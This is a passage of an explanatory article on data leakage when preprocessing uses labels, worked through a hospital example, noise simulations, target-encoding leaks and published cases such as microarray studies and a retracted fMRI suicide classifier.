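# Data leakage from preprocessing that uses the labels, and how to keep data cleaning independent of the target

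## What does it mean for preprocessing to depend on the label, and when is that leakage?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as patients into ill and well, or emails into spam and legitimate mail. Before training one, analysts prepare the data by dropping faulty records, filling in missing values, rescaling measurements, turning categories into numbers and removing columns that look useless. This work is called preprocessing. Some of it uses the label, which is the outcome the classifier is supposed to predict, and the reported performance can then be far better than anything the classifier will achieve on new cases. This fault is a form of data leakage. Preprocessing can also use the label properly, and it takes some care to tell when.

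### A table of patients

Suppose a hospital has records on 200 patients and wants a classifier to predict who will develop heart disease within five years. The records are in a table with one row per patient and columns for age, weight, blood pressure, cholesterol, the clinic where the patient registered, and the levels of 1,000 blood proteins. These columns are the features, which the classifier uses to make its prediction. The target is heart disease within five years, and a patient's label is the recorded value of the target, ill or well. Of the 200 patients, 60 fell ill and 140 did not.

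Training adjusts a classifier until its outputs match the labels of the cases it learns from, so a good match on those cases is little evidence that it will work on new ones. Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues (2023), in *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines*, give the extreme example of a classifier that copies the label of the most similar case in its training data. It is always right on the training data, because every case is most similar to itself.

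So the hospital trains on 150 patients and measures performance on the other 50, the held-out data. If 50 patients seem too few for a steady estimate, it can use cross-validation. It splits the 200 patients into five parts (folds) of 40, trains on four and tests on the fifth, repeats this until each fold has been the test set once, and averages the five results.

The simplest measure of performance is accuracy, the share of patients the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy can be misleadingly high when one class is much larger than the other. For example, a classifier that labels everybody as well is correct for 70% of these patients. Researchers therefore often report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who fell ill has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who stayed well. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1. If 15 of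 the 50 held-out patients fell ill and 35 did not, there are 525 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.80 means the classifier ordered 420 of them correctly.

### Preprocessing as part of the model

Analysts commonly centre a measurement such as blood pressure by subtracting the average from every reading, so T(x) = x − m, where x is a patient's reading and m is the average. This is a fitted step because the analyst has to estimate m from data. Converting weights from pounds to kilograms is also preprocessing, but it uses no data from other patients. Sasse and colleagues make the same distinction, but they call work on one sample at a time "data preparation" and reserve "preprocessing" for transformations that run across samples.

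When a new patient arrives, the hospital computes f(T(x)) by subtracting m and running the classifier f on the result. Changing m may therefore change the risk score, which is why Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, treat preprocessing as "an inseparable part of the learning algorithm". They recommend learning T from the training set alone, training f on the transformed training set, and then applying the fitted T and f to the held-out cases and scoring the predictions. In cross-validation, the analyst repeats these steps for every fold.

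The value of m will therefore differ a little from fold to fold, and so will any list of chosen features. This variation is fine, even though the hospital will eventually use only one m and one list, because validation estimates the performance of a complete learning procedure (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026, *Model validation in machine learning*). Here the procedure is the whole routine that turns a table of patients into a working classifier, so a fair test has to run all of it.

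### What counts as leakage

The standard definition comes from *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012). Leakage happens when the data contain information about the target that "should not be legitimately available" to learn from. Labels are information about the target, but the definition can't exclude all use of them because training requires some labels. Information is not legitimately available if the classifier would not have it when predicting a new case.

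Such information can enter through a column or through a row. (Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, summarizes Kaufman and colleagues' scheme as illegitimate features and illegitimate training examples.) Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, give an example of a column leak, a study that predicted hypertension with the use of anti-hypertensive drugs as one of its features. A new patient without a diagnosis would not be taking the drugs yet, and for a patient who was already taking them the prediction would be trivial. Preprocessing did not cause that leak. It usually causes leakage through rows, when cases that the analyst set aside for testing influence the learning.

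To prevent leakage, Kaufman and colleagues prescribe a "learn-predict separation". Any step that estimates something from data is part of learning, and may use only the cases and labels set aside for learning. The results of learning are then fixed before prediction begins, and no information from the cases being predicted can change them. If an analyst breaks this rule, the inflation in the reported figure is the reported performance minus the performance of the same analysis without leakage.

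### Four ways to fit and apply a step

Whether a step respects that separation depends on which data the analyst used to estimate T and what input T needs when applied to a patient.

Suppose the analyst wants to select 20 of the 1,000 proteins as features. Using only the 150 training patients, she ranks the proteins by how far their average level differs between ill and well patients, and keeps the top 20. This step is label-dependent, meaning that its result would change if the labels changed, but it is legitimate. With so many proteins and so few patients, some of the 20 will be flukes, but there is no reason to expect the same flukes among the other 50 patients, so the held-out score will show that those proteins are worthless.

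Suppose she instead runs the same ranking over all 200 patients before she splits them. A protein can now be selected partly because it happens to separate ill from well among the 50 patients on whom she will later test the classifier. Those chance differences recur in the test because she used the test patients to select the proteins. The code is nearly identical to the legitimate version, except that the ranking now uses the held-out labels.

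A preprocessing step can also go wrong when it is applied, if it needs the patient's own label. Suppose some cholesterol readings are missing, and the analyst fills each gap with the average for the patient's outcome group, which is 6.1 for those who fell ill and 5.4 for those who stayed well. The step is now a function T(x, y) that needs the label y as well as the features x, so it can't be applied to a new patient, whose label is unknown. For a held-out patient with a missing reading, the filled-in value reveals the label. Computing the two averages from training patients only does not prevent this, because the analyst still uses the held-out patient's label to choose between them. A reviewer who checked only where the averages came from would miss the leak.

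Finally, the analyst might centre blood pressure on the average of all 200 patients. That step is label-blind, because shuffling the labels would not change the result. But the average includes the held-out patients' readings. A patient whose reading is 40 points above the mean of the other 199 raises the overall mean by 0.2, so the centred reading is 39.8. It would be 40 if the patient were left out of the average. Moscovich and Rosset point out more generally that, after such a step, held-out cases no longer have the same distribution as new cases that go through it, so the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. In practice the effect is usually very small, as Roth found across 2,047 datasets.

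### The new-case test

Most research classifiers never reach a clinic, but Sasse and colleagues point out that imagining deployment helps catch mistakes. For preprocessing, this means asking whether a step could be applied, unchanged, to one new case whose label nobody knows. The group-average cholesterol fails this test because choosing the group requires the label.

In this test, "unchanged" has to cover how the step is fitted as well as how it is applied. Otherwise, a step that picks 20 proteins using all 200 patients would seem to pass, because the analyst can keep the same 20 columns for a new patient without knowing any label. The safe way to run the test is to remove each held-out patient's label before any work begins, then check whether the step could still have run and given the same result. Ranking the proteins over all 200 patients fails this check because the ranking uses the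 held-out patients' labels.

Here is how five more steps on the hospital's table come out.

Converting weight from pounds to kilograms passes, since it involves one patient and a constant.

Filling in missing blood pressures with the median of the 150 training patients also avoids leakage, because we compute the median before seeing the new patient.

The analyst might next divide patients into younger and older at the age that best separates ill from well among the training patients. This step uses the labels heavily, but it passes because the hospital needs only a new patient's age to apply the cut-off, say 58.

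Target encoding replaces the name of each clinic with the share of its patients who fell ill. It leaks if that share is counted over all 200 patients, because a held-out patient's figure then includes that patient's own outcome. The leak is easy to overlook because the hospital could also look up the figure for a new patient's clinic, but that figure would not include the new patient's outcome. With 40 clinics of five patients each, a held-out patient's label makes up a fifth of the number used to predict it. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) gives the general rule: in a category of c cases, a case's own label enters its encoding with a weight of roughly 1/c. In the leakage-safe version that Sharma tested, the figures for held-out cases come from training cases only.

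Deleting every patient with a doubtful diagnosis from the whole table, because doubtful labels are bad data, is also a mistake. The hospital learns that a diagnosis is doubtful only after making it, so it cannot exclude these patients when it makes predictions. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study that used machine learning to predict autism and excluded the borderline cases. Those are often the hardest to diagnose, so leaving them out of the test probably made the results too optimistic.

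Researchers disagree about whether to call that last mistake leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan do, because they define leakage broadly, as a spurious relationship between features and target arising from how researchers collected, sampled or preprocessed the data. Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024), in *Don't Push the Button!*, object that this definition conflates leakage with an unrepresentative test set, which biases the evaluation but passes no knowledge from the test data into the training. Their objection to the term is reasonable, but it matters less to anyone reading the reported score, which under either name describes a population from which somebody has removed the difficult patients by looking at their diagnoses. Deleting doubtful cases only from the training rows does not cause this problem, because the held-out patients remain as they would arrive at the clinic.

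### "Never uses labels" and "never uses held-out data"

Much of the advice on avoiding leakage rests on one of two standards that people often confuse, "never uses labels" and "never uses held-out data". Centring blood pressure on all 200 patients meets only the first, and ranking the proteins on the 150 training patients meets only the second.

Moscovich and Rosset show that preprocessing done before cross-validation can bias the resulting estimate even if it ignores the labels. Filtering by variance, merging rare categories and rescaling can each do this, and the bias can make a model look worse as well as better. They quote a passage from *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a textbook by Hastie and colleagues, which insists that selection happen inside cross-validation but makes an exception for "initial unsupervised screening steps", meaning steps that ignore the labels. The textbook's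 example is to keep the 1,000 predictors with the highest variance across all 50 samples before cross-validation starts, on the grounds that a filter that doesn't use the class labels gives those predictors no unfair advantage.

Others now apply the stricter rule about held-out data. Kapoor and Narayanan count any preprocessing of the entire dataset as leakage, including imputation, the filling in of missing values. Baygin and colleagues require every data-dependent operation to exclude the observations used to estimate performance, whether or not the operation involves a class label. Kaufman and colleagues define leakage in terms of information about the target, so centring on all the patients is better described as a breach of the learn-predict separation than as a leak of the label. It is still worth avoiding, since fitting the step on only the training patients takes almost no extra effort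 and software can enforce it.

The stricter rule is too strict in one setting, transductive learning, which Apicella and colleagues discuss. There, the task is to make predictions for a fixed set of cases that the analyst already has. If the hospital wanted predictions for exactly those 50 patients and would never use the classifier on anyone else, the analyst could legitimately include their blood pressures in the average, but still could not use their labels.

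For steps that run as code, the standard to aim for is "never uses held-out data". "Never uses labels" would needlessly rule out sound methods such as feature selection within the training data. The held-out standard doesn't suit cleaning by hand, because an analyst who has looked through all 200 rows to decide which readings are typing errors cannot repeat the work for each fold without remembering the patients she has already seen, but she can do it with the label column hidden.

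## How does choosing features with all the labels make noise look predictive?

When the hospital's analyst ranked her proteins on all 200 patients, chance differences among the held-out patients influenced which proteins she kept. With enough features to choose from, selecting them this way can make a classifier look almost perfect on data that contain no information about the labels. The effect is clearest in a table of random numbers, because we know in advance that the true error is 50%.

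### Fifty cases and 5,000 features of noise

Suppose a table has 50 cases, 25 in class A and 25 in class B, and 5,000 features. Every value is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, independent of class, so no classifier can do better than chance on new cases. The analyst calculates each feature's correlation with the label across all 50 cases, keeps the 100 features with the strongest correlations, and cross-validates a classifier on only those features.

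For any single feature, the true gap between its average in class A and its average in class B is zero. An average of 25 of the feature's values has a variance of 1/25, so the measured gap has a variance of 2/25, or 0.08, and a standard deviation of √0.08, or about 0.28. With so few cases, a gap of 0.2 or 0.3 is ordinary.

Here, ranking the features by correlation is almost the same as ranking them by the size of this gap, so the analyst keeps the 2% of features with the largest gaps in either direction. In a normal distribution, the most extreme 2% of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations from the mean, and on average they lie 2.67 standard deviations from it. The chosen features therefore all have gaps above roughly 0.66, and the average gap is 2.67 × 0.28 = 0.75. In 5,000 features of noise, we should expect about 100 gaps of that size by chance.

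A gap of 0.75 in one feature is not much use for classifying, since values within each class have a standard deviation of 1. But the analyst has 100 such features. She reverses the sign of those that are higher in class B, so that class A is higher on all of them, and adds them into one score. The class averages of this score differ by 100 × 0.75 = 75. Within a class the features vary independently, so their variances add up to 100, and the score has a standard deviation of only 10. The class averages are therefore 75/10 = 7.5 standard deviations apart, and a cut-off halfway between them would misclassify fewer than one case in 10,000.

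### Why cross-validation misses the problem

Cross-validation is supposed to expose this sort of fluke. Suppose the analyst uses ten folds of five cases. In each round, the classifier learns from 45 cases whether high values of each feature indicate one class or the other, and where to put the cut-off. It doesn't use the labels of the other five cases, so the training step itself causes no leakage.

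But the analyst measured those gaps of 0.75 on all 50 cases, including the five held-out cases. On each chosen feature, a class A case lies on average about 0.38 to the class A side of the midpoint. This applies equally to the held-out cases, because every case counted equally in the ranking. The classifier also learns the right direction for each gap, because removing five cases typically changes a gap by about 0.09, far too little to reverse one of 0.66 or more. So the held-out cases fall on the expected side of the cut-off almost every time.

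If the analyst had picked 100 features at random instead, the 45 training cases would still show gaps by chance, averaging about 0.24. The five held-out cases would not tend to repeat those gaps, and cross-validation would correctly give an error near 50%.

Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman ran this simulation for *The Elements of Statistical Learning* with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each case the label of the most similar training case. Over 50 runs, the cross-validated error averaged 3%, while the true error was 50%. The 3% is higher than the error of the summed score because a nearest-neighbour classifier bases each prediction on a single case, which makes it noisier. On the 100 chosen features, the squared distance between two cases averages about 200 if they share a class and 250 if they don't, but it varies by about 30 from pair to pair, so the closest case is occasionally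 in the wrong class.

### More features, more cases

The same calculation works for other sizes of table. With n cases in two equal classes, the standard deviation of a gap is 2/√n. If the analyst keeps k features out of p, the classes end up

separation = 2a√(k/n)

standard deviations apart, where a is the average size, in standard deviations, of the most extreme k/p of a normal distribution. For 100 features out of 5,000, a is 2.67. The table below gives the result for other numbers of cases and features, always with 100 features kept and a true error of 50%. The apparent error is what cross-validation would report for the summed score.

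| Cases | Features to choose from | Average gap | Separation | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.7% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 0.75 | 7.5 | under 0.01% |
| 50 | 50,000 | 0.95 | 9.5 | under 0.01% |
| 200 | 5,000 | 0.38 | 3.8 | 3% |
| 500 | 5,000 | 0.24 | 2.4 | 12% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 35% |

Adding features makes the problem worse, but slowly. Going from 500 to 50,000 features less than doubles the separation. More cases help, because averages over more cases vary less. But even with 5,000 cases, far more than most of the biomedical studies discussed below had, the apparent error is still 15 percentage points too low.

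Real data will not match these figures exactly. Genes that are active together, for example, tend to share the same chance correlation with the labels, so 100 of them contain fewer than 100 independent chance correlations and the spurious separation is smaller. Some real features also predict the target, and if a classifier's true error rate is already low, leakage can't make its measured error rate much lower.

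### Selecting again in every fold

To do this properly, the analyst sets aside the first five cases before calculating any correlations. She ranks all 5,000 features on the other 45, keeps the top 100, trains the classifier and tests it on the five. Then she puts the five back, discards her list, and starts again with the next fold.

In the training cases, the chosen features look slightly better than before. The standard deviation of a gap is now 0.30, the chosen gaps average 0.79, and the two classes of training cases are 7.9 standard deviations apart. But because the held-out cases had no part in the choice, their values on those 100 features are fresh random numbers with an expected gap of zero, and the classifier gets half of the cases wrong on average. The error rate in a single run can easily be 43% or 57%, because the share of heads in 50 coin tosses varies by about that much.

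The analyst finishes with ten different lists of 100 features, but she needs only one for the classifier she publishes. The final classifier should be built from all the cases, as Simon explains in *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* (2003), so she can rank the features on all 50. She should not use that ranking when estimating the classifier's error.

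### Gene-expression classifiers

Cancer researchers ran into this problem early. Around 2000 they began to use microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample. They usually had fewer than 100 samples. Several groups reported that two or three genes were enough to classify tumours with almost no errors.

In *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) checked such results on two well-known datasets. One covered 2,000 genes in 62 colon samples, 40 from tumours and 22 from normal tissue. The other covered 7,129 genes in 72 leukaemia samples, 47 of one type and 25 of another.

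In one analysis they used forward selection, which starts with no genes and repeatedly adds whichever gene most reduces the cross-validated error. The classifier was Fisher's linear discriminant, a weighted sum of the chosen genes. The cross-validated error calculated during selection was 6.5% for the colon data and zero for the leukaemia data, with three genes in each case. When they repeated the selection inside every fold, the errors were about 15% and 5%. They had already used the labels of all the samples to cut each dataset to 400 genes and ignored the resulting bias, which they judged to be small, so even these errors may be slightly too low.

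In the noise example, the analyst ranked features by correlation and then calculated the cross-validated error. Forward selection keeps genes because they lower the cross-validated error, so the reported figure is the best of many attempts.

Ambroise and McLachlan also tried backward elimination, which trains a classifier on all the genes, drops those with the smallest weights, and trains again. The classifier was a support vector machine, which fits the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the classes. For an independent check, they randomly split the colon data into two halves of 31 samples 50 times, each time selecting genes on one half and measuring the error on the other. The lowest error on the untouched half was 17.5%, with 26 genes. Ten-fold cross-validation with the selection repeated in each fold gave a similar error, which is good evidence that repeating the selection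 corrects the bias. Using all the samples, they estimated the bias from selecting genes outside the folds at 10 to 15 percentage points for the colon data and 2 to 3 for the leukaemia data, where the classes are easier to tell apart.

Splitting the data many times does not help if the features were already chosen using all of it. Ambroise and McLachlan describe an earlier analysis of the same datasets by Xiong and colleagues, who chose three genes using every sample, then made 200 random splits into training and test sets and averaged the test errors. The average error was 10.7% for the colon data and zero for the leukaemia data. Every sample in those test sets had helped to choose the genes.

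Ambroise and McLachlan shuffled the labels of the colon samples 20 times to see how the method would perform with no signal. When they selected the genes outside the cross-validation, the average error was close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with only eight. When they selected the genes inside it, the average error was between 40% and 45%. This is close to the error from guessing on these data, where the classes are unequal and assigning labels at random in the same proportions would be wrong about 46% of the time. Shuffling the labels also works as a general test for leakage.

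Simon, Radmacher and colleagues (2003), in *Pitfalls in the Use of DNA Microarray Data*, ran a similar experiment on simulated data, and Simon gives the results in his review. Each dataset had 20 samples with 6,000 random values apiece, and they arbitrarily called ten samples class 1 and ten class 2. They then counted the errors for each dataset in three ways:

| How they estimated the error | Result on pure noise |
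|---|---|
| Testing on the training samples, with no cross-validation | No errors in 98.2% of datasets |
| Cross-validating after selecting genes on all 20 samples | No errors in 90.2% of datasets |
| Cross-validating the gene selection too | Median of 11 errors out of 20 |

Cross-validating after the selection was therefore hardly better than not cross-validating at all. The correct method, repeating the selection in every fold, removes the bias, but its results still ranged from 0 to 20 errors. With only 20 samples, even a correct analysis can look very accurate by chance.

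Simon also describes a breast-cancer study in which the researchers calculated the error both ways. Among 44 patients who stayed free of disease for five years, the classifier got 12 (27%) wrong with improper cross-validation and 18 (41%) wrong with proper cross-validation. The researchers put the correct figure, 41%, only in the supplementary results on a website, and the invalid 27% received more attention.

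### How many cancer studies had the flaw

Dupuy and Simon (2007), in *Critical Review of Published Microarray Studies for Cancer Outcome*, checked how common such mistakes were. They collected 90 studies that related gene expression to relapse, death or response to treatment, and examined the statistics of the 42 published in 2004. Of the 28 that built a classifier, 12 gave a biased estimate of its accuracy.

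Of the 13 studies that used cross-validation, 12 had made the mistake of using the test samples' outcomes at an earlier stage. None of the 15 studies with a separate test set had done so. The sample is small, but there is a plausible reason for the difference. A researcher who keeps the test samples in a separate file has to retrieve them to make the mistake. In cross-validation, all the samples are in one table from the start, and choosing the genes seems like a routine step before the real analysis. Korkmaz (2026), in *bioLeak*, observes that biomedical researchers still often treat this kind of filtering as preliminary data cleaning.

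Dupuy and Simon found the same bias in studies that clustered patients and had no classifier to test. In 13 of 28 such studies, the researchers first chose genes that differed between patients with good and bad outcomes, then clustered the patients on those genes and presented the match between clusters and outcomes as a discovery. Among 10,000 genes of pure noise, about 500 will differ significantly between the outcome groups at the usual 5% level. Clustering on those 500 will largely reproduce the outcome groups, for the same reason that the summed score separates classes A and B.

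Half of the 42 studies had at least one of three basic flaws. The third flaw was poor control of false positives in searches for individual genes. The flaws were less common in journals with a higher impact factor, which measures how often researchers cite a journal's articles. Even so, 10 of the 20 articles in journals with impact factors between 6 and 10 had at least one of the flaws.

### A brain-scan classifier for suicidal thoughts

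In 2017, the psychologist Marcel Just and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that a classifier trained on brain scans could identify young people with suicidal thoughts. They used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity, to scan 17 young people who had reported suicidal thoughts and 17 who had not, while each considered a list of 30 words. The classifier put 31 of the 34 people (91%) in the correct group under leave-one-out cross-validation, in which each held-out fold is a single person.

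*A critical reappraisal of predicting suicidal ideation using fMRI* (Verstynen and Körding, 2021) describes how Just and colleagues chose the features for their classifier. Just and colleagues first looked for clusters of brain tissue that responded consistently when a person saw the same word again, leaving out the held-out person each time. That step was sound, and it produced about 25 regions, 11 from the suicidal group and 14 from the controls. The final classifier used only five of those regions and six of the 30 words. Just and colleagues described a stepwise search for the combination of words and regions that gave the highest accuracy, and this search appears to have used everybody, including the people on whom they then tested the classifier. Verstynen and Körding had to infer part of this because Just and colleagues had not shared all of their code.

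Such a search can easily find flukes. Adding one word at a time until there are six means trying about 165 combinations, not counting any choice of regions. If 165 classifiers each guessed at random about 34 people, the best of them would probably get about 25 right, or 74%. A stepwise search can do even better because each step adds to the lucky choices of earlier steps.

Verstynen and Körding reran the published classifier with different sets of features:

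| Words | Regions | Accuracy | People classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 6 | Original 5 | 91% | 31 of 34 |
| Original 6 | All | 65% | 22 of 34 |
| All 30 | Original 5 | 59% | 20 of 34 |
| All 30 | All | 41% | 14 of 34 |

They called the last row the only truly unbiased model. Its accuracy is not meaningfully different from chance, since guessing would give 17 correct, plus or minus about three. Their own stepwise search selected one word, "vitality", and two regions, only one of which was among the original five. The accuracy with those features was 32%.

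The fall from 91% to 41% doesn't isolate the inflation, because a classifier that uses all the words and regions might also miss a real signal that a good selection would have found. The right comparison would repeat the stepwise search for each held-out person, with that person's data excluded, but Verstynen and Körding thought the sample was too small for completely unbiased selection. They did show that the 91% depended on one particular set of words and regions, and that nobody had tested that set on people whose data hadn't been used to choose it.

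Dukart, Weis and colleagues (2021) had already raised similar doubts in *Towards increasing the clinical applicability of machine learning biomarkers in psychiatry*. They identified six settings in the analysis, including the minimum size of a cluster, whether to leave out the visual areas at the back of the brain, and the manual copying and replacing of a cluster for a single control participant. Just and colleagues had described these settings as ad hoc choices and reported no search for the best values. Yet all six were set to the values that gave the highest accuracy, and even a minor change often lowered it substantially. This doesn't prove that anybody tuned the settings against the labels, but it is the pattern that tuning would produce. Trying a few values by hand and keeping the one that scores best has the same effect on the reported accuracy as an automated search.

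According to Retraction Watch's *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans* (2023), Verstynen came back to the paper in 2020 while looking for examples for a data science course. Körding couldn't reproduce the result and at first assumed the error was his own. After a month of working with the code, he began to suspect the method. He wrote to Just and colleagues that April, and he and Verstynen submitted their critique to the journal in the summer. While revising their reply, Just and colleagues confirmed that the method was flawed, and they retracted the paper in April 2023. They wrote in the retraction note that they had overestimated the accuracy because "the features of the classifier were tuned to that particular dataset". By then other researchers had cited the paper 134 times.

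Just and colleagues had said they would try again with new data, and they have now published the result in *Neural Representations of Death-Related Concepts Identify Conceptual Alteration of Self in Suicidal Youth* (Just, Mason and colleagues, 2026). The new study had 154 participants, 89 of them with suicidal thoughts, and focused on brain regions that earlier research had linked to thinking about oneself. Dolan (2026) reports in *How “mindreading” AI detects hidden suicidal thoughts* that the accuracy was about 57 to 61%. Labelling all 154 participants as suicidal would be right 58% of the time, so if the reported figure is plain accuracy, the classifier adds very little. If the figure gives the two groups equal weight, there may be a real but weak signal, though the accuracy is still far below 91%.

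## How do target encoding, supervised binning and supervised projection leak?

Some preprocessing steps use the labels to calculate new columns, whereas feature selection uses them only to decide which columns to keep. Target encoding turns categories into numbers, supervised binning divides a measurement at cut-points chosen using the labels, and supervised projection replaces many features with a few weighted sums. Each is legitimate if the analyst fits it using only the training cases, but target encoding needs an extra precaution even then.

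### Target encoding and smoothing

The usual way to give a classifier a category such as the patient's clinic is to add one yes-or-no column per clinic. That works for 40 clinics but not for a million user names. Target encoding needs only one column, the share of each clinic's patients who fell ill. Shares from small clinics are unreliable, so analysts usually pull them towards the overall average:

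encoding = (ill patients in the clinic + a × p) / (patients in the clinic + a)

Here p is the share of all patients who fell ill, and a sets the strength of the pull, called smoothing. If p is 0.3 and a is 5, a clinic where three of five patients fell ill gets 4.5/10 = 0.45 instead of 0.6, while a clinic where 300 of 500 fell ill stays at almost 0.6.

Target encoding is worth fixing rather than avoiding. *Regularized target encoding outperforms traditional methods in supervised machine learning* (Pargent, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2021) compared seven ways of encoding categories on 24 datasets, and smoothed forms of target encoding consistently did best.

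### A worthless column with an AUC of 0.75

Suppose a table has many categories of five cases each, and a coin toss decides every label, so the category is unrelated to the label. Before splitting the data, the analyst encodes each category as the average label of its five cases.

A positive case contributes a 1 to its own category's average. The other four cases contribute two more positives on average, so its encoding averages 3/5 = 0.6. A negative case contributes a 0, and its encoding averages 2/5 = 0.4. The full distributions are:

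| Encoding | Share of positive cases | Share of negative cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/16 |
| 0.2 | 1/16 | 4/16 |
| 0.4 | 4/16 | 6/16 |
| 0.6 | 6/16 | 4/16 |
| 0.8 | 4/16 | 1/16 |
| 1 | 1/16 | 0 |

If we draw one positive and one negative case from different categories, the positive case has the higher encoding 63.7% of the time, and the two tie 21.9% of the time. If each tie counts as half, the AUC is 0.637 + 0.109, or about 0.75. The encoded column alone gives this AUC on both held-out and training cases.

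The same calculation gives an AUC of 0.88 for categories of two cases, 0.68 for ten and 0.58 for fifty. Smoothing does not help here because, when all the categories are the same size, it moves every encoding towards 0.5 without changing their order, so the AUC is still 0.75. The effect is usually much smaller on real tables, averaging about 0.02 in AUC in Roth and Sharma's benchmarks, partly because the other features may already predict well.

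### Why a clean split is not enough

Suppose the analyst now calculates the clinic averages from the 150 training patients alone and uses them to encode every patient. The reported score is not inflated, because the held-out labels are not used. But each training patient's encoding still includes that patient's own label, unlike the encodings of new patients, so the classifier learns to rely too heavily on the column.

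*CatBoost* (Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example in which every case has its own category, as with an ID number. In the training data, every positive case then gets a higher encoding than every negative case, so a single cut-off separates them perfectly. New cases all have unseen IDs, so they all get the overall average p and therefore the same prediction.

scikit-learn's *Target Encoder’s Internal Cross fitting*, a worked example from a widely used Python library, shows a milder version. It has 50,000 simulated cases and three categorical features, of which one is informative and two are noise. One of the noise features has almost as many categories as there are cases. A linear model trained on ordinary target encodings explained 86% of the variation in the target on the training data but only 63% on the test data. When the encodings of the training cases excluded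 their own labels, the figures were 80% and 79%.

### Why leaving out only the case's own label fails

Encoding each training case by the average label of the other cases in its category still leaks the label. The overall averages in the coin-toss example don't reveal this, since positive and negative cases now both average 0.5. Within a single category, though, positive cases get a lower value than negative ones. If three of five cases are positive, the other four include two positives for each positive case and three for each negative case, so the encodings are 0.5 and 0.75. A classifier that can identify the category from some other feature can then infer the label from the encoding.

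Prokhorenkova and colleagues demonstrate this with a feature that has the same value for everybody. Suppose all 150 training patients, 45 of them ill, attend the same clinic. Each ill patient gets 44/149 = 0.295 and each well patient gets 45/149 = 0.302. A decision tree, which classifies by a series of cut-offs, can separate them perfectly at 0.299. A new patient gets 45/150 = 0.300, so the tree predicts that every new patient will stay well.

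The failure is visible in the held-out patients here. If the analyst had instead calculated these encodings over all 200 patients before the split, the held-out patients would have the same values, 0.296 for ill and 0.302 for well. The tree would then get a perfect score from a column that contains no information.

### Out-of-fold encoding

A better repair leaves out a whole group of cases at a time. For the hospital it works like this:

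1. Set aside the 50 held-out patients, then divide the 150 training patients into five groups of 30.
2. Encode the patients in each group with clinic averages from the other 120 training patients.
3. Train the classifier on these encodings.
4. Recalculate the clinic averages from all 150 training patients, and use them to encode the held-out patients and any new ones. A patient from an unfamiliar clinic gets the overall average.

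In cross-validation, the analyst repeats the whole procedure inside each outer training set. scikit-learn's *TargetEncoder* splits the training data into five groups by default, but only if the programmer calls `fit_transform`. Calling `fit` and then `transform` instead encodes each training case with its own label included, and the documentation discourages it. *TabDAG* (2026), a paper on automated feature engineering, adds that the overall average used for smoothing should also exclude the case's own group. This exclusion matters much less, because an average over all the training cases is the same for every case and cannot by itself separate positives from negatives.

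The extra computation is only a few more rounds of averaging. The main drawback is noise. Each training patient's encoding uses only four fifths of the training data, and patients from the same clinic can have up to five different values. A little of the reverse leak also remains. If most of a clinic's ill patients fall in one group, that group gets a low encoding for the clinic. Using more groups gives each average more data but strengthens this effect. In the extreme case of one patient per group, the method is the same as leaving out only the patient's own label.

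### Ordered target statistics

Prokhorenkova and colleagues' CatBoost trains a sequence of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It puts the training cases in a random order and encodes each case's category using only the labels of the cases before it.

Suppose five training patients from one clinic are ordered ill, well, well, ill, well, with p = 0.3 and a = 1. The first patient has no predecessors and gets 0.3. The second has one ill predecessor and gets (1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.65. The remaining three get 0.43, 0.33 and 0.46. A new patient's encoding uses all five labels and is 2.3/6 = 0.38. The reverse leak disappears because each training patient's encoding depends only on the labels that came earlier in a random order, not on how many ill patients the rest of the clinic contains.

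Patients near the start of the order get very noisy encodings because their averages are based on few labels. CatBoost therefore switches between several random orders as it builds its trees, which adds computation. A simpler alternative is to calculate the averages on one part of the training data and train the classifier on the rest, but then neither step uses all the data. Pargent and colleagues report that in Prokhorenkova and colleagues' own comparison on eight datasets, the ordered method did best, this simple split came second, and ordinary target encoding did worst.

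### Weight of evidence

Credit scoring has its own version of target encoding, called weight of evidence. It divides a category's share of all repaid loans by its share of all defaulted loans, then replaces the category with the logarithm of the result. If tenants took out 30% of the repaid loans and 60% of the defaulted ones, "tenant" becomes ln(0.3/0.6) = −0.69. Pargent and colleagues describe the method as almost identical to target encoding without smoothing.

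Weight of evidence leaks in the same way. In the coin-toss example, it puts the categories in the same order as their average labels (or the reverse, depending on which outcome counts as positive), so it separates the classes just as well.

Lenders also use weight of evidence for numbers such as income, after dividing them into bands. A band may contain thousands of borrowers, so one borrower's label barely affects the band's value. But the labels also influence the bands if the lender chose the boundaries by looking at who defaulted.

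### "Optimal" cut-points

Cancer researchers often divide patients into high and low groups by the level of a marker in the tumour, then compare the groups' survival. To choose the dividing line, many have tried every possible value and kept the one with the smallest P-value. The P-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the marker were unrelated to survival. Researchers usually call a result significant when its P-value is below 0.05.

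Altman, Lausen and colleagues (1994) examined what this search does to the P-value in *Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors*. According to Altman's (1998) summary in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, a worthless marker comes out as significant about 40% of the time instead of 5%. Ten independent tests would produce at least one false positive about as often. The search may try many more than ten cut-points, but neighbouring ones divide the patients in almost the same way, so their results are far from independent.

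A standard formula corrects for the search:

corrected P = φ(z) × (z − 1/z) × ln[(1 − ε)²/ε²] + 4φ(z)/z

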